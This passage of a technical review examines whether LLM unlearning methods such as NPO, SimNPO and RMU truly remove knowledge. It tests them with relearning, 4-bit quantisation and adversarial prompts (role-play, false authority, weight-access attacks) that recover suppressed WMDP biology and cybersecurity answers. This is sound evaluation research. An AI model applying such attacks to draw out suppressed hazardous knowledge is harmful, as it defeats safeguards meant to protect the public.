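To say where an author was born, a model has to recognise the name, retrieve the birthplace and put it into words. Weakening any of these steps makes the answer less likely, and the loss doesn't depend on which step was weakened. The gradient weights of NPO and SimNPO shrink as the answer's probability falls, so training does little more to change the steps that still work. Restoring the weakened step later can bring the answer back.

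Lowering the probability of one answer also raises the probability of others. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* argues that NPO and similar losses move much of the lost probability to answers with a related meaning. Suppose a model words the correct answer in two ways, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and gives a wrong answer with a probability of 0.1. If training removes only the first wording and the other two answers keep their proportions, their probabilities rise to 0.75 and 0.25. The model no longer uses the wording in the forget set, but it is still right three times out of four. The paper calls this "spurious unlearning" and describes cases on TOFU's 10% task with Llama 3.2 1B in which answers scored close to zero on the usual measures but still gave the information in other words.

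### What would count as evidence

Dorna and colleagues used relearning and 4-bit compression (quantisation) to check measures of forgetting, but the same tests can also check unlearning methods. For relearning, the fair comparison is again with a retrained model given the same fine-tuning.

Adversarial prompts, like compression, can show that an unlearned model still has the forgotten answers, as long as the prompts do not supply those answers. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, discarded one automated attack because its prompts kept hinting at the right option.

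A failed attempt to recover the material is weaker evidence about whether it remains in the model than a successful one. A better attack might have worked, or the model might be too badly damaged to answer.

### Relearning on TOFU

Fan and colleagues used NPO and SimNPO to unlearn the 200 questions in the forget set of TOFU's 5% task, then fine-tuned the resulting models on 40 of those questions for three passes. They chose either the questions with the shortest answers or a random sample, and repeated the random version five times. SimNPO's forget quality was higher than NPO's and fell more slowly. NPO did worse after relearning on the shortest answers than on random ones, while SimNPO was robust to both. Fan and colleagues attribute this to SimNPO treating short and long answers more evenly.

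This test compares the two methods with each other, but it does not show how much either removed, because no retrained model went through the same fine-tuning. A retrained model would also learn the 40 answers. If forget quality covers all 200 questions, changing 40 truth ratios can open a gap of up to 0.2 between the cumulative distributions, which would lower forget quality to about 0.0007. A model that had never seen the forget set could therefore fail after the same fine-tuning.

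SimNPO's slower decline may also be because relearning had to raise the probability of the forgotten answers from a lower starting point. On this task, their average probability was about 0.03 after unlearning with SimNPO, compared with 0.06 with NPO.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tests a wider range of methods, including NPO, RMU and AltPO, and warns that accuracy scores can be misleading. One of its relearning tests trains the model once on the whole forget set. This gives the model every missing answer, so a comparison with a retrained model matters even more in that test.

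### Training that resists relearning

*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) combines NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation. Ordinary training lowers the forget loss L_f at the current weights θ. The sharpness-aware version minimises the highest loss within a small distance ρ of them:

min over θ of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_f(θ + ε)

Each step first finds the small change ε to the weights that would most undo the forgetting, then updates the weights to reduce the loss with that change applied. The forgetting should then survive small later changes to the weights, including those from brief fine-tuning.

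On WMDP, the sharpness-aware version resisted relearning much better than plain NPO when the relearning was heavier. More of the knowledge also stayed forgotten after fine-tuning on 60 examples of news articles, school mathematics or film reviews. Such data cannot teach a model about biological weapons, so any knowledge of them that returned was already in the weights. Fine-tuning on unrelated data is therefore a cleaner test of whether forgotten knowledge remains than relearning on the forget set.

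Results on real text are less encouraging. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) fine-tuned an NPO model on a random part of MUSE's news articles and found that more than 100 steps could reverse the unlearning. The sharpness-aware version collapsed catastrophically in the same kind of test. Even where sharpness-aware training works, it may only make suppression harder to undo, since its loss still depends only on the probability of the given answers. Both papers tested it with NPO, so it is unclear how much it would help SimNPO.

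### Storing the weights in four bits

Companies often compress a model's weights from 16 bits to 4 before releasing it. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested whether unlearning survives this step. It cites an earlier paper, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), which reported that up to 83% of the forgotten material could be recovered.

They attribute this to the small size of the updates. Four-bit quantization rounds each weight to one of only 16 levels. For many of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B, the closest levels are about 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ apart. Sadhu and colleagues estimate that unlearning spread over the whole model can change each weight by only about 2 × 10⁻⁶ without harming retained abilities. Most weights would therefore round to the same level as before, which would undo the forgetting.

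Rounding the weights during compression erases most of the individual changes, but not necessarily their combined effect. If the weights lie at random positions between levels, about one in 400 is close enough to a boundary for such a change to push it across. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is about 20 million. Each of these weights moves by a whole step, so the update becomes noisy but the average change stays the same.

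The results fit this more moderate expectation. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Model and topic | Original (%) | NPO, 16-bit (%) | NPO, 4-bit (%) | SimNPO, 16-bit (%) | SimNPO, 4-bit (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 76.3 | 44.3 | 42.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chemistry | 53.3 | 25.3 | 22.7 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
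| Llama 3.1 8B, cybersecurity | 47.7 | 34.0 | 34.3 | 27.0 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B, biology | 80.3 | 28.3 | 32.0 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B, chemistry | 56.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 24.0 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B, cybersecurity | 53.7 | 36.0 | 39.3 | 27.0 | 40.3 |

Only one of the twelve comparisons shows a clear recovery. The accuracy of the Qwen model unlearned with SimNPO rose by 13 points on cybersecurity, half of what it had lost in unlearning. The other changes are under four points in either direction. The scores are all multiples of 1/300, which suggests 300 questions per test and a standard error of two to three points, so these changes could be due to chance.

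SimNPO's stable scores on Llama are poor evidence of removal, because the unlearned models could barely answer multiple-choice questions on any subject. Their MMLU scores fell from 60.3% to between 19.5% and 29.5%. Sadhu and colleagues also traced which internal connections had contributed to the right answers and measured how much unlearning had changed them. On Llama, SimNPO changed these connections more than any other method did, but it also changed the rest of the model a great deal, which they interpret as broad damage.

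The paper promotes its own method, MANSU, and some of its claims about other methods are unreliable. Its text reports recoveries of six to seven points for every gradient-based method on Llama biology, but its table shows five points for gradient ascent and a two-point fall for NPO. The paper also says a frozen reference model keeps SimNPO's updates small, although SimNPO has no reference model.

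### WMDP++: attacks and neighbouring questions

Diamant and colleagues extended WMDP in two ways. They attacked each unlearned model with three kinds of adversarial prompt and reported the highest accuracy. They also had GPT-5.2 write "boundary" questions about safe topics close to the dangerous ones, 100 each for biology and cybersecurity. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology ones.

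These are the biology results:

| Model | Method | Plain questions (%) | Strongest attack (%) | MMLU (%) | Boundary questions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 69.1 | – | 60.1 | 100 |
| | RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 |
| | NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 36 |
| | SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29 |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 65.9 | – | 58.7 | 98 |
| | RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 47 |
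| | NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 42.3 | 26 |
| | SimNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | 47.4 | 67 |

SimNPO lowered Llama's accuracy on plain questions almost to chance. The strongest attack then recovered 79% of the lost accuracy, compared with 62% for NPO and 7% for RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations. The attack changed only the prompt, so the recovered knowledge came from the weights unless the added text pointed to the right options. RMU's low recovery under the same type of attack suggests that the text did not. SimNPO had therefore suppressed most of this knowledge without removing it. On cybersecurity questions, SimNPO similarly lowered Llama's accuracy from 44% to 28%, and the strongest attack raised it back to 39%.

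That attack requires access to the model's weights. The other two don't, and they left SimNPO's accuracy on Llama biology at 24.67%. This is some reassurance for a company that keeps its weights private, but not for one that publishes them.

It is still not evidence that the knowledge is gone. Diamant and colleagues also placed solved example questions from three sources before the dangerous ones, and SimNPO scored exactly 24.67% each time. The model most likely gave the same letter to every question, since its score was identical with five kinds of prompt. With solved examples, it also scored exactly 25% on the safe boundary questions. The longer prompts seem to have stopped the model from answering properly.

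SimNPO also lowered Llama's general knowledge score by 23 points and its accuracy on the boundary questions from 100% to 29%. RMU did no better on the boundary questions, so it may have resisted attack on Llama partly because it disabled biology as a whole. RMU's result on Zephyr is more convincing, because the model kept almost all of its general knowledge and still gained only five points under attack. Diamant and colleagues did not attack the models on the boundary questions. If the strongest attack also restored those answers, much of the damage to safe knowledge would be suppression too.

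### How much tuning explains

SimNPO behaved very differently on Zephyr. It lowered the biology score by only about 20 points and preserved the most accuracy on boundary questions, although RMU preserved more general knowledge. The SimNPO model scored 46% on plain questions and lower under the strongest attack, so 46% is the better estimate of what a user could still get from it.

Diamant and colleagues trained the Llama SimNPO model themselves, but used a public release from OPTML-Group for the Zephyr one. Fan and colleagues report 26% on biology for SimNPO on Zephyr, 20 points lower than Diamant and colleagues measured. The two papers agree to within two points on SimNPO's MMLU score and on both of NPO's scores, so a general difference in testing probably doesn't explain the gap. The released SimNPO model may not be the one that Fan and colleagues evaluated.

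The learning rate used for Llama may have been too high. Fan and colleagues searched between 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for WMDP. Diamant and colleagues started their search at 10⁻⁵ and chose 10⁻⁵ for NPO and 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ for SimNPO, which is seven times the highest rate Fan and colleagues tried. This could explain why SimNPO removed more general knowledge than NPO from Llama but less from Zephyr.

Diamant and colleagues chose settings that lowered accuracy on dangerous questions while preserving MMLU scores. They did not choose them for resistance to attack or accuracy on boundary questions, so SimNPO might do better on both with other settings. But the aggressive version left most of the knowledge recoverable, and the mild version left much of it available to anyone who asked. The researchers did not identify a setting that avoids both problems.

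### Adversarial questions about TOFU's authors

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) applied four of the same methods to TOFU with Llama 3.2 3B in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*. They used the library in which Dorna and colleagues had ranked SimNPO first. To test the model adversarially, they asked it each of the 40 questions in the 1% task using eight kinds of prompt, such as role-play or a false claim of authority. A second language model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. A third scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

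| Method | Forget quality, 1% task | Forget quality, 10% task | Attack success, 1% task (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | – | – | 87.5 |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3 |

NPO, SimNPO and AltPO did best on plain questions, but under attack all four methods scored within 15 points of the original model. The two-point difference between NPO and SimNPO is six responses out of 320. RMU did worst here, although it had resisted attack best on WMDP++. The tasks and attacks differ too much to say why, but RMU's resistance does not hold in every setting.

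The success rates probably overstate how much forgotten material the attacks recovered. A human who checked ten responses agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. One of the errors was a SimNPO answer that gave the jobs of an author's parents as architect and journalist instead of florist and game developer. It scored 0.739, apparently because it had the form of the right answer. A retrained model would also give well-formed wrong answers, so some attacks on it would count as successes too. Gupta and colleagues do not report a success rate for a retrained model, so there is no way to tell how much of the 75% comes from remaining knowledge.

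They also do not report a success rate for unmodified questions. The attack category closest to a plain question succeeded between 77.5% and 82.5% of the time, about as often as most of the others. The models may therefore have been giving similar answers without any attack, and high forget quality on only 40 questions does not rule this out.

Translating the questions into seven other languages, without any attack, produced far fewer apparent leaks, at 3% of 1,116 responses. But this part of the study identified leaks by word overlap with the true answer. It found none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, as expected if the models replied in those scripts and the true answers were in English. Without a result for the model before unlearning, the low rate is weak evidence of removal.

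Individual responses are better evidence. The paper's main example is a SimNPO model that correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, but a model could guess that from his name. Other answers are much harder to guess. The AltPO model named the French literary prize that Al-Kuwaiti had won, and the NPO model reproduced verbatim a long sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his writing. Those two models had clearly kept some of what they were supposed to forget.
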